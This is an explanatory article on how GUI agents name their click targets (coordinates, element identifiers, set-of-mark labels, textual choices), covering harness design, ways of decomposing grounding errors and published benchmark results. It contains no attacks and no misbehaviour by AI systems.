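# Changing how GUI agents name their targets: pixel coordinates, element identifiers and set-of-mark labels

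## Four ways for an agent to name what it wants to click

A GUI (graphical user interface) agent is a program that operates software through the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that people use. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "submit the expense form", and an AI model decides step by step where to click and what to type. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 87 such agents, built for web browsers, Android phones and desktop computers.

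To click a button, an agent has to write its target down in a form that other software can act on. It can give screen coordinates, a code that identifies the button in the page's structure, a number from a labelled screenshot, or the letter of an option in a written list. The form it uses is its *action representation*. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only what one model saw of a page and how it named its targets moved its success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

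A fall like that may mean that the agent lacks a skill the new form requires, such as judging positions in a picture, or that it has the skill but a habit from training interferes. Telling these apart takes care, and it helps to know first what happens between an instruction and a click.

### From instruction to click

Sager and colleagues write the loop down as follows. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything running on it. The agent gets only a partial view, the observation $o_t$, for instance a screenshot of the window in front. Given that observation and the user's instruction $i$, it picks an action:

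$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

Here the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over possible actions. Useful agents also need some memory of earlier steps. The action changes the computer's state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps.

A language model can only output text. The software around it, the *harness*, builds the model's input, parses its output and carries out the action. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in BrowserGym, a widely used research framework for web agents. The model writes something that looks like a function call, and the harness converts it into code for Playwright, a library that controls a browser. If the conversion or the click itself fails, the harness puts the error message into the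 model's next observation. A click can fail, for example, when an auto-complete menu has just covered the "Google Search" button the agent is trying to press.

An agent can choose the right button and still fail to click it because the harness can't parse what it wrote. The *action interface* is the set of rules for how the agent must write an action: the action names, the format of their arguments, how the target is represented and, if there are coordinates, the scale they use (the *coordinate convention*). *Grounding* is the step from an intended action, such as "click Submit", to a specific target on the screen.

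Besides taking a screenshot, a harness for web pages can use two structured descriptions of the page. The first is the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of objects that the browser builds from the page's markup to represent all its elements, attributes and pieces of text. The second is the *accessibility tree*, which the browser builds from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties an entry can have: a name ("Submit"), a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (checked, collapsed). The quality of the entries depends on whoever built the page. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* recommends that developers give important elements the correct roles and states and an accessible name, but many developers don't do this.

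Both trees can be very large. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that some accessibility trees exceed 100,000 tokens (the chunks in which a model reads text) and some raw DOMs exceed a million. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes one screen of a truck-rental site with 423 elements. The screen took 186,490 tokens as markup and 1,445 as an image. Harnesses therefore trim the trees before the model sees them, and the agent can no longer name the elements they remove.

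### The same button four times

The examples below use an invented page, 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, with a form on it. A "Submit" button, 80 pixels by 40, is near the bottom with its centre at (640, 500), and a "Cancel" button is next to it. Each example shows one click on "Submit" in a different representation.

| Representation | What the model receives | What it writes | What the harness does |
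|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | A screenshot | `click(640, 500)` | Rescales the numbers if necessary and clicks at that point |
| Element identifier | A text listing with the line `button "Submit" [e12]` | `click("e12")` | Looks up e12 in the page and clicks that element |
| Mark number | A screenshot with a box numbered 7 around the button | `click(7)` | Looks up which element got number 7 and clicks it |
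| Textual choice | A question with written options, among them `C. button "Submit"` | `C` | Looks up which element option C stands for and clicks it |

With coordinates the harness has almost nothing to do. It may have to change the scale, since many models do not write screen pixels. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a grid of 999 by 999 for every phone, whatever its resolution, and converts with

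$$x_{\text{pix}} = \text{round}(x / 999 \cdot W), \qquad y_{\text{pix}} = \text{round}(y / 999 \cdot H)$$

for a screen $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high. On the invented page, a model with this convention would write (500, 694) for "Submit", and the harness would click at (641, 500). Being one pixel off does no harm, because any point inside the button will do. But the button covers only about a third of one percent of the screen, and the model has to find it by eye.

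With an *element identifier*, the model doesn't have to locate its target on the screen. The harness gives each element a short code and prints the codes in the listing, and the model copies one. BrowserGym offers both this form and coordinates, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show the same "Upvote" button as `click("169")` and as `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`. A slightly wrong coordinate usually still hits the target, but a slightly wrong identifier names another element (e11 may well be "Cancel") or none. Identifiers also expire. In the tool that connects language models to Playwright, a code is valid only until the page changes, according to Playwright's *Snapshots*. After that, the harness rejects it with an error and suggests taking a new listing.

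*Set-of-mark labels* are numbered boxes that the harness draws over the screenshot. The model looks at the screenshot and answers with a number, so it has to match a box to the element inside it and read the label correctly. Someone also has to decide which elements get a box. BrowserGym gives each element a yes-or-no flag for this, and also provides the position and size of its rectangle, which makes the boxes easy to draw.

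*Textual choice* turns grounding into a multiple-choice question. In the version Zheng and colleagues tested, the main model first uses the screenshot to describe its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A small separate model ranks the elements of the page and keeps the top 50. The main model then gets these as written options, in groups of 17, and picks the one that matches its description, or "none". A typical page in their data had around 600 elements, so the ranker removes more than nine tenths of them before the main model chooses.

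One harness can support several of these forms. Playwright's tool uses element identifiers by default and offers coordinate clicks as an option. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends coordinate clicks for maps, charts, image editors and pages that draw their content on a canvas, where the accessibility tree may have no separate entry for the agent's target. In one of its examples, a gear icon has no accessible name, so the agent reads the listing but can't tell which entry is the gear. It then takes a screenshot and clicks at (850, 45).

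### Where a click can go wrong

The four forms put the difficulty in different places. A simple way to keep track is to split a successful click into four conditions, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{intent}) \times P(\text{recall}) \times P(\text{selection}) \times P(\text{execution})$$

For a click to succeed, the agent must choose the right target, and that target must be among the candidates the harness offers. The share of steps on which the target is among them is called the *candidate recall*. The agent must then identify the target by copying its code or writing a point inside its rectangle, and the harness must carry out the click.

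Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent that chooses from a list has 0.90 for intent, 0.85 for recall, 0.90 for selection and 0.98 for execution. A coordinate agent built on the same model also has 0.90 for intent. Its recall is 1.00 because it can name any point on the screen, and its execution is 1.00 because the mouse always clicks somewhere. Its selection is worse, at 0.80.

- List-based agent: 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.67
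- Coordinate agent: 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.72

The coordinate agent succeeds more often, 0.72 to 0.67, although it is worse at picking out a target that both agents can name. Out of 100 steps, the list-based agent loses about 10 to wrong intentions, 13 or 14 to targets missing from the list, 8 to wrong picks and 1 to failed execution. A better list would recover the steps lost to missing targets, but a better model would not. If the list's recall rose above roughly 0.91, the list-based agent would come out ahead. The gap between the two scores therefore partly reflects the code that filters the list.

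Recall is easy to measure separately, since it only takes a log of the candidates and a record of the right answer. To measure intent, Zheng and colleagues had human annotators read the model's description of its next action and mark the element it meant, which left out the model's own attempt at selection. With GPT-4V, a strong model at the time, this "oracle" beat the best automatic grounding method by 20 to 30 percent. *D-GARA* (2025), a robustness benchmark for phone agents, also separates choosing an action from locating its target. The agent chooses its action from the screenshot, and the coordinates come either from the agent or from the app's structure file. Gemini 2.5 did far worse when it had to supply the coordinates, which the paper attributes to such agents being able to choose the right action but not locate its target.

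The factors are harder to separate in practice. Coordinates have a recall of 1.00 only for elements in view. If "Submit" is further down the page, a coordinate agent has to scroll first, while a DOM listing may already contain it. In *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025) account for this difference in their scoring. An agent that reads the page structure gets credit for every function in the DOM, while an agent that works from screenshots gets credit only for those on the screen. Execution can also be hard to distinguish from selection. When a menu covers the "Submit" button, a click by identifier can fail with an error message, but a click by coordinates lands on the menu and raises no error. The formula counts this as a selection failure, even though the agent pointed to exactly where the button was.

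The weakest assumption is the shared 0.90 for intent, because an agent's decisions depend on what it has read, and a list-based agent has read different input from the others.

### What a fair swap holds fixed

An *action-interface swap* is an experiment that changes how the agent must express its actions but keeps the tasks and the environment the same. The results are informative only if little else changes, but swapping the interface tends to change a surprising number of other things.

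The model should be the same version with the same settings, and each task should start from the same state with the same instruction. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) control these conditions strictly. They run each of 519 web tasks twice, with a fresh server state, browser and conversation every time, and change one thing about the website between the runs. Another comparison in their paper is less controlled. Agents that read the page as text passed 21 to 51 percentage points more of the unmodified tasks than screenshot-only agents with the same models, but the two groups ran in different harnesses, the browser-use library for text and BrowserGym for screenshots. The harness may account for some of that gap, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

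The budget has to match as well, and equal step counts may not ensure that. Guan and colleagues allow 20 steps per task. In three of their four set-ups, a step is a single action. In the fourth, which again uses the browser-use library, a step can hold up to four actions, so the agent can take up to 80. They acknowledge that this set-up isn't directly comparable and treat it as a reference point.

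Even with one action per step, an action can accomplish more in one interface than in another. In the benchmark by Nica and colleagues, an agent with identifiers fills in a text field with one command, `fill(bid, value)`, while an agent with coordinates needs two actions, one to click into the field and one to type. On a long form the second agent runs out of steps sooner, which would lower its score even if every click were accurate.

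The success check must not depend on the interface. A check that compares the chosen element with a reference element has to treat a point and an identifier differently, and one that relies on the agent's own report favors confident agents. It is safer to check what actually happened. Guan and colleagues use a small program that inspects the state of the page and applies the same rule to every set-up. Yin and colleagues score the data on the server, which also catches runs in which the page displayed "Saved" but saved nothing.

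Differences in error messages are easier to overlook. After a wrong identifier, the harness often returns an explicit error message, which gives the agent a hint, while after a wrong coordinate the agent gets only the next screenshot. Whoever runs the swap has to decide whether to treat this difference as part of the representation or as an accident of the harness, and either choice is reasonable.

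The observation is the hardest thing to hold fixed. An agent can answer with a mark number only if the screenshot has marks, and with an identifier only if it can read the identifiers somewhere, so the input usually changes along with the output. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the agent answers with identifiers when it gets a screenshot plus the accessibility tree or a screenshot with numbered boxes, and with coordinates when it gets a plain screenshot. The first two set-ups differ in what the agent sees but not in its form of answer. Switching from either one to the plain screenshot changes both, so a drop in performance could come from losing the text or from having to write coordinates.

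A clean test varies what agents see separately from how they name targets. Varying only the input is fairly common. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on a desktop, uses one set of actions with coordinates on a 1920 by 1080 screen, and shows agents either the screenshot alone or the screenshot with the accessibility tree. *WindowsWorld* (2026) likewise compares plain screenshots, screenshots with numbered boxes, and screenshots with the tree, mostly with a single action format. These designs measure the value of extra input. A test of the naming method would give every agent the same screenshot and tree, and ask some for identifiers and others for coordinates.

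Even then, an agent can name its target by coordinates without looking at the picture. Playwright's listing can include each element's rectangle, so if "Submit" appears there with its left edge at 600 and a width of 80, the agent can calculate that its horizontal center is at 640. The test would then not measure how well the agent can find elements by sight. The full grid of observations and actions also always has one empty cell, because a bare screenshot contains no identifiers for an agent to copy.

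### A missing skill or a learned constant

Suppose someone runs a swap with all of this under control, and the agent still does worse. What has it shown?

Developers usually train a GUI agent on one interface. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training data, writes every recorded step as a call to a single tool called `computer_use`, and the agent uses the same tool when deployed. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) draws on Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and the Chrome browser, so its screens vary widely, but every action is still a call to `computer_use` with one of 14 fixed action names. A consistent format is sensible because it makes the data easier to combine and the output easier to parse. But because the tool never changes, this training does not push the agent to check which tool it has or how to format the arguments.

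A *learned interface constant* is a feature of the interface that never varied in training and that the agent has come to rely on. It could be a tool's name, the order of the arguments or the scale of the coordinates. Anyone with the training data can check that a feature never varied, but finding out whether the agent relies on it takes experiments. A model that learned from plenty of other text and code before its GUI training may handle a new tool name without difficulty.

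Two agents could miss the "Submit" button from the earlier example for different reasons in a harness that expects screen pixels. One cannot tell where the button is and clicks on an empty part of the page. The other can locate the button, but all its training used the grid of 999, so it writes (500, 694) despite the new instructions. The harness reads this as pixels and clicks 100 pixels to the left of the button and 174 below it. Both agents score zero, and both count as selection failures in the formula above. The first agent needs to learn to locate buttons, while the second needs only one line of conversion code in the harness or some training in which the scale varies.

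An agent may fail from both habit and a missing skill. Sager and colleagues suspect that agents trained on structured text learn shortcuts, such as finding the right field of an email form because its code happens to be `email-sender`, and then fail on sites whose developers wrote no such code. Their hypothesis concerns the content of pages more than the format of actions, but the same thing could happen with an action interface. An agent that could always rely on a constant feature of its interface may never have learned the skill that the feature replaced. If the feature were removed, the agent would still rely on it out of habit and would also lack the skill to work without it.

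## Element identifiers, descriptions and textual choices

An agent that names its targets by identifier or by choosing among written options works from a list of page elements. The harness makes this list by converting the page to text and usually shortening it. Either step can remove the target or make it hard to recognize.

### From page to list

A listing usually has one line per element, with its identifier, role, name and, for a form field, its value. *Region4Web* (2026), which studies how web agents should receive a page, takes this layout from BrowserGym. For the invented expense page, with a settings icon and a feedback box added, it might look like this:

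```
[e3]  heading "Expense form"
[e8]  textbox "Amount" value="48.50"
[e11] button "Cancel"
[e12] button "Submit"
[e15] button ""
[e20] heading "Send us feedback"
[e21] textbox "Your message"
[e22] button "Submit"
```

Some harnesses explain the notation in the prompt. For example, the prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) explains that in a sample line, "[40]" is the identifier, "link" is the role and "About" is the text.

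BrowserGym removes containers that have no properties of their own from the listing, including those that group related items. The two forms on this page therefore become one flat list, and only the order shows which "Submit" belongs to which form. *Region4Web* keeps a container if at least two of its branches have visible content. It also fills in some missing names, using the file address for an image and the destination for a link. The settings icon, e15, would still have no name because it is a button.

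Real pages are much longer. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 real websites, where the average page had 1,135 elements. Its agent, MindAct, shortens the page in two stages. Simple rules first remove elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, which leaves 580 on average and loses the target on about 5% of the steps in the training data. A small language model then scores each remaining element based on the task, the earlier actions, and the element's tag, text, main attributes and neighbours in the tree. The 50 highest-scoring elements go to a larger model.

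The target was among the 50 candidate elements on 88.9% of steps for new tasks on familiar websites, and on about 85% for unfamiliar websites and unfamiliar domains. The larger model chooses from five candidates at a time, plus a "None" option. The elements it picks go into new groups, and the process repeats until one is left or the model has rejected them all.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether choosing from options helps by training two versions of the same small model, Flan-T5 base. One version writes out the target element, and the other picks an option. Picking raised element accuracy from 20.2% to 43.6% on new tasks and from 13.9% to 32.1% on unfamiliar websites. Each version was trained on its own format, so the gap doesn't come from training on one format and testing on the other. The simplest explanation is that picking is easier to learn, but the picking version also gets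 several rounds to reach its answer, which may have helped.

### Three ways to ground a description

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4V on a cleaned version of this dataset that pairs every page with a screenshot. Their agent, SeeAct, described earlier, puts its next action into words before it chooses an element. They compared three ways of choosing the element, along with the human oracle. The table gives the share of steps in which both the element and the operation (click, type or select) matched the reference, for 30 tasks from each test set.

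| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Image annotation | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human oracle | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

With element attributes, GPT-4V writes the target's type and exact text, for example a button that reads "Find Your Truck". A program then searches the DOM for a match and, if it finds several, asks the model to pick one. This method uses no candidate list, so a ranker can't drop the target, but it still came last. Many elements have no text, or the text that describes them belongs to a neighbouring element, so the search has nothing to match.

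With image annotation, GPT-4V identifies its target by a set-of-mark label, and only the candidates chosen by the ranker are labelled. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps where GPT-4V described the right action but the grounding was wrong. In 54 of them, the target had no box or no label, and GPT-4V made up a number when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46, it found the right box but failed to match it to its label, often giving the number of a neighbour.

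In some of those 54 steps, the ranker had dropped the target before GPT-4V saw the boxes, so the step would have failed even though "NA" was the correct answer. But textual choices started from the same top 50 candidates, so missing candidates can't explain why image annotation did 18 to 19 points worse. The paper's introduction gives the difference as "up to 10%", which doesn't match its table. The form of the label also affected the results. In a separate test, step success was 24.3% with numbers at the bottom left of each box and 17.2% with single letters in the same place.

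Textual choices characteristically fail when options are identical. One page had three "Schedule" buttons with exactly the same HTML, so even if GPT-4V had identified its target in the screenshot, it couldn't match that button to an option. Zheng and colleagues found that it tends to choose the first of the identical options.

The human oracle beat textual choices by 22.8, 32.3 and 20.1 percentage points on the three test sets. On 90 tasks on live websites, the agent completed 37.8% with textual choices and 51.1% when a person carried out its intended actions. The difference grew on longer tasks, because an early wrong click affects later steps.

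### Planning errors and grounding errors

In *From Grounding to Planning*, Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) used the same dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that current techniques can handle grounding and that planning is the main bottleneck.

One study tested grounding alone by giving the agent the page's elements and a one-step instruction that named the target, such as "Click Submit". The best version, GPT-4o with a text list and a marked screenshot, found the right element on 703 of 777 steps, or 90.4%. Without the screenshot, it managed 88.3%. To test planning, the study took those 703 steps and gave the agent only the overall task and its earlier actions. The best configuration in the main comparison chose correctly 49.1% of the time. Even when the list had only two elements, one of them the target, accuracy was only 86%.

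The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. In the SeeAct table, 35 to 38% of steps were wrong even when people did the grounding, and the error rate was another 20 to 32 points higher when GPT-4V did its own. Planning therefore caused more errors than grounding on all three test sets, although the paper's title emphasizes grounding by calling GPT-4V a generalist web agent "if grounded". Zheng and colleagues asked how much better grounding could help, while Shlomov and colleagues asked how much would still be wrong afterwards, and both found that the amount was large.

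They do differ on how good grounding already is. Dividing SeeAct's scores for textual choices by its oracle scores suggests that grounding succeeded on roughly 50 to 68% of the steps that a person could ground, well short of the 90.4% that Shlomov and colleagues report. The tests were not equally hard, though. Shlomov and colleagues started with 1,000 steps and removed 223 because the target shared its name with another element or had no usable name. That is reasonable if the instruction consists of the name, since a person couldn't find those targets either, but it excludes the "Schedule" buttons. Counting all 223 as failures, the harshest treatment, would lower grounding accuracy to 70%.

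The instructions were also easier because they used the target's recorded name, whereas GPT-4V had to describe the target from a picture in its own words. Shlomov and colleagues also ranked elements against the instruction for the current step. SeeAct used MindAct's ranker, which ranks elements against the overall task and earlier actions, so it could drop the element that GPT-4V had just described.

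Some of the "planning errors" in both papers are probably sensible actions, because Mind2Web has one reference path per task and counts any step off that path as wrong, even if it would have worked. With human grounding, SeeAct completed 13.3% of whole tasks when scored against the reference path and 51.1% on live websites. Still, almost half the live tasks failed with a person doing the clicking, so planning looks like the larger source of failure there as well.

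Shlomov and colleagues also measured what a long list costs. They put the target on the list every time and varied the number of other elements:

| Elements on the list | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 75% | 70% | 64% | 62% | 58% | 47% |

With a real ranker, a longer list includes the target more often but makes it harder to pick. The improved ranker kept the target in the top 30 on 83% of steps. Multiplying that by the table's 62% accuracy when the target is guaranteed to be in the list gives about 0.52, close to the measured 49.1%. With 50 candidates, recall rose to 92%, but accuracy with the target guaranteed fell to 58%, and the measured result was 48.7%.

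### Ranking after the plan

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune4Web*, shorten the list after the agent has decided what to do. A planner looks at the screenshot and writes a sub-task, such as "Find the destination field". A language model turns the sub-task into keywords with weights, and a fixed Python program uses them to score every interactive element on the page. In simplified form, the score of element $e$ is

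$$S(e) = \sum_{k}\sum_{t \in e} w_k \cdot \alpha(k,t) \cdot \beta(t)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of keyword $k$ and $t$ runs over the element's pieces of text. The factor $\alpha$ is highest for an exact match and lower for a partial or fuzzy one, and $\beta$ is higher for visible text than for class names and similar attributes. The 20 elements with the highest scores go to a third stage, the grounder, which picks one. The language model never has to read the whole page.

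On the expense page, suppose the keyword is "submit" with a weight of 10, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 for an exact match in visible text. Buttons e12 and e22 both score 10. The program attaches loose text, such as a heading, to the nearest control, but the heading "Expense form" is nearest to the Amount field, so it doesn't help separate the buttons. Both make the shortlist, which protects recall but leaves the grounder to choose between them.

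Zhang and colleagues report that pruning raises grounding accuracy from 46.80%, when the model reads the original page, to 88.28%, when it picks from 20 elements. Both figures come from Qwen2.5VL-3B, a small open model, after fine-tuning. They cover single steps on which the model is given the correct sub-task, so they don't measure planning.

The filter kept the target on 97.46% of steps, and the same model chose correctly on 90.28% when the list always included the target. Multiplying these rates gives 88.0%, close to the reported 88.28%, so most of the remaining errors are wrong picks. The 46.80% is harder to interpret because the paper gives no recall for the unpruned page. Some pages run to 100,000 tokens, so the model may have failed to pick targets that were in its input, or the harness may have cut those targets out.

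When the planner has to write the sub-task itself, the best version of the agent succeeds on 45 to 52% of steps. In a small live test, Zhang and colleagues compared their filter with asking the language model for a shortlist. GPT-4o completed 42.1% of tasks either way, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini went from 26.3% to 31.6%. The paper describes 30 tasks, but these percentages only fit a set of 19, so GPT-4o-mini's gain looks like a single task.

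In the same paper, with 20 candidates and the target guaranteed to be among them, Qwen2.5VL-3B scored 12.0% before fine-tuning and 90.3% after fine-tuning on only about 5,000 steps. GPT-4o scored 82.8% with no special training. Before training, the small model may have lacked the skill of matching a sub-task to an element, or it may have had the skill but not the habit of answering in the form the grounder needs. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but a count of answers that the harness couldn't parse would help.

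The advantage of written options over coordinates also depends on the models. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o with UGround, a model trained to output coordinates, at 46 to 48% element accuracy on this benchmark, and SeeAct's textual choices at 38 to 46%.

### Targets that a list cannot name

How often the list omits the target varies a lot. *From Context to Action* (2024) tested small rankers on WebLINX, a benchmark in which a user directs the agent through a conversation. On one test set, the target was in the top ten only 53.5% of the time.

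Models also respond differently to a missing target. GPT-4V made up labels in SeeAct's image-annotation test. In tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 instead often chose "None" on the grounds that the task couldn't be finished on the current page, which was usually true because most tasks span several pages. It picked the right element only about 20% of the time. An option such as "None" therefore needs a separate test that includes cases with and without the target.

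Some controls never reach the ranker because the page structure doesn't contain them. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) gives the example of Godot, a program for making video games, whose accessibility tree contains only the buttons to close, minimize and enlarge the window. The researchers also found no entries for the title and subtitle boxes on a Google Slides page, and they cite a survey in which 77% of mobile apps had missing labels.

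Information about an element can be missing even when the element is there. In one task from *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), the agent has to count table rows with a certain background colour. The accessibility tree lists 12 rows and no colours, so a text-only agent can't do the task, but an agent with a screenshot can. Text works better in other tasks, such as when a customer's priority level is stored in an attribute that the page never displays. If an agent fails the colour task after a switch from screenshots to text, the failure isn't evidence about its habits or its skill with identifiers. Some developers combine the tree with screenshots because of gaps in accessibility data, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025).

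Identifiers that websites generate automatically can also change while the element stays the same. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which records agents' actions so that it can replay them, shows an input field with the id ":r3:" in one build of an application and ":r7:" in the next. It therefore gives the agent a temporary number to click with, and stores a description built from roles, labels and visible text. *ProgramDistill* refuses the action if the description fits more than one element, which could happen with the two "Submit" buttons on the expense page. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) has a long set of rules for replacing unstable codes with placeholders, covering dropdown lists, tooltips and window numbers, among other things.

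Harnesses differ in whether the codes they assign to elements last from one step to the next. *Region4Web* uses identifiers that survive changes within a page, so that it can track an element across steps, while other harnesses renumber the page each time. Suppose an agent clicked e12 three steps ago and now copies that code from its history without looking at the current listing. This works if identifiers last, but if the page has been renumbered, it produces an error or a click on something else. An agent trained only with lasting identifiers could learn this shortcut, which would be a learned interface constant in the sense defined earlier.

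### Renumbering and shuffling

An easy test for such a shortcut would be to give every element a new code while keeping the page and the order of the list the same. No published experiment seems to do this. *StressWeb* (2026) adds redundant and obfuscated structure to pages, but that changes far more than the codes.

Chi and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of the elements in a little over 50 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. The model saw a text list and a screenshot with numbered boxes. GPT-4V's success rate fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 1.5's from 64% to 37%. A separate table puts GPT-4V at 44% after shuffling, which gives an idea of the noise. Shuffling lowered Gemini's success rate about as much as deleting the text of every element did. The drop may be smaller on other tasks, because Chi and colleagues picked ones that the original agent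 had already completed with the normal order.

The experiment also changed the identifiers, because each element's number reflects its position in the list, but the numbers are probably not the main cause. Chi and colleagues noticed that agents often use neighbouring entries as clues, and there may be no other clues in a flat list. If the expense page were shuffled, e12 could end up under "Send us feedback", and the agent would lose information that any reader of the list would need. Consistent with this explanation, ordering elements by their position on the screen recovered part of GPT-4V's loss, 54% with reading order and 61% with an order that keeps nearby elements together.

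To separate the two effects, one group of runs would use new codes in the old order, and another would use the old codes in a new order. The first change removes nothing the agent needs, so a drop in performance there would suggest either a habit or trouble copying an unfamiliar kind of code. Using ordinary numbers for both sets of codes would rule out the copying problem.

There is more evidence on the order of written options, but it comes from text questions, not GUI agents. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) proposes that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right and also favors certain positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that, in legal questions, this preference depends mainly on an option's position and less on its letter. Order may hardly affect a recent model on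 easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed at most 2.4% of the answers of gemma4-31b, an open language model that got around 97 to 99% of these questions right.

If the same holds for GUI agents, the order of the options should matter little when a page has one obvious target and much more when it has three "Schedule" buttons. GPT-4V's tendency to take the first "Schedule" button fits this, but Zheng and colleagues don't report any test that rotated the options.

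## Set-of-mark labels drawn on the screenshot

In a text listing, the two "Submit" buttons on the expense page differ only in their codes. In a screenshot they are easy to tell apart, because one is below the expense form and the other is below the feedback box. Set-of-mark labels let an agent choose its target from the picture without writing coordinates.

### From the page to a click

The harness first has to find the elements, and on a web page it can get them from the browser. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) uses JavaScript to put a box and a unique ID on every element that a user can interact with.

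Where the page structure is missing or incomplete, the harness can work from the pixels. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and text recognition finds written labels. The harness can then box controls that are missing from the accessibility tree, such as most of the buttons in the Godot editor. But the pixels don't show which regions respond to a click, so the harness may box a decorative picture and miss a text field with a faint border.

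Some harnesses combine elements from the DOM with text found in the screenshot. *See, Plan, Snap* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in Scratch, a programming language for children in which the user builds programs by dragging blocks together. Its harness takes elements from the DOM, drops those that are off the screen or hidden, and adds any text that a recognition program finds in the screenshot. The harness usually deletes recognized text as a duplicate if it lies entirely inside a DOM element's box. The agent gets the result as a written list, but a harness could use the same boxes to draw marks.

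The harness then draws the boxes and numbers, and keeps a table of which number belongs to which rectangle. If the model answers `click(7)`, the harness looks up rectangle 7 and clicks its centre. For a rectangle with its top left corner at $(x_0, y_0)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the centre is

$$(x, y) = \left(x_0 + \frac{w}{2},\; y_0 + \frac{h}{2}\right)$$

The first "Submit" button has its corner at (600, 480) and measures 80 by 40 pixels, so the click lands at (640, 500).

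If the centre of the box is the wrong place to click, execution fails even though the model picked the right element.

### From photographs to web pages

Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) and tested it mostly on photographs. GPT-4V could describe a picture well but could hardly give accurate coordinates for an object in it, such as a dog. They used segmentation models to divide each picture into regions and drew a number on each region. The model then doesn't need to give coordinates, because it can read the numbers and write them in its answer. When they asked for the laptop behind the beer bottle, GPT-4V answered with the laptop's number.

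Numbers can overlap when one region contains another. Suppose the "Submit" and "Cancel" buttons are inside a wide bar that has the same centre as "Submit", (640, 500). If every number went in the centre of its region, the numbers for the bar and "Submit" would be on top of each other. The algorithm in the paper therefore starts with the smallest region, so "Submit" gets its number first. For the bar, it excludes the area the buttons take up and puts the number at the point farthest from any edge of what remains. If a region is so small that the number would cover it, the algorithm puts the number slightly outside.

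With marks and no extra training, GPT-4V beat the best specially trained model on RefCOCOg, which tests whether a model can find the object that a phrase describes. Yang and colleagues also report that marks significantly improved GPT-4V's performance on tasks that require grounding. The samples were small, between 71 and 100 images or videos per task, because the researchers had to enter everything through the ChatGPT website. GPT-4V's advantage over the trained models was also partly due to the segmentation models, which had already outlined the objects, so GPT-4V only had to choose among the outlines.

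A few months later Koh and colleagues brought the method to web agents with VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. All of the tasks require the agent to understand images. In one, the agent has to look at a picture of a man and add something like what he is wearing to a wish list. The agent names its targets by ID rather than by coordinates because, according to Koh and colleagues, many of the best models at the time had not been explicitly trained to point at elements so precisely.

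They report that their agent with marks substantially outperformed the other baseline agents, especially on visually complex sites. But the best success rate was 16.4%, compared with 88.7% for people. The advantage over text-only agents can't all come from the marks, because the agent with marks also had a screenshot.

### What marks ask of a model

GPT-4V had difficulty matching numbers to boxes in SeeAct, and a model must also ignore the marks when it looks at the rest of the page. A label of 20 by 16 pixels covers a tenth of the "Submit" button, which is harmless, but it covers more than half of an icon 24 pixels square. Moving the label outside the icon keeps the icon visible but puts the number closer to other elements, so the model may match the number to the wrong one. The model may also read a label as part of the page's text. If a 7 ends up just in front of the amount 48.50, the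 model may read 748.50.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the type of mark to suit the image, with no numbers on a picture full of numbers and no letters on a screenshot of a document. Many GUI screens contain both numbers and text, so either type of mark can be confused with the content. On a calendar with numeric marks, for example, the 14th of the month might get the label 22. An agent asked to book the 22nd could then answer 22 and book the 14th. Colour or a frame around the label could help, as long as the page doesn't use the same style for something else.

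Some evidence suggests that models have to learn to use marks. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4V was the only model they tested that could ground its answers in the marks. The other models did much worse with the same kind of marked image, so drawing marks on a screenshot isn't enough by itself. But it's unclear from this result whether a model needs training on marks in particular or just better vision and more general training.

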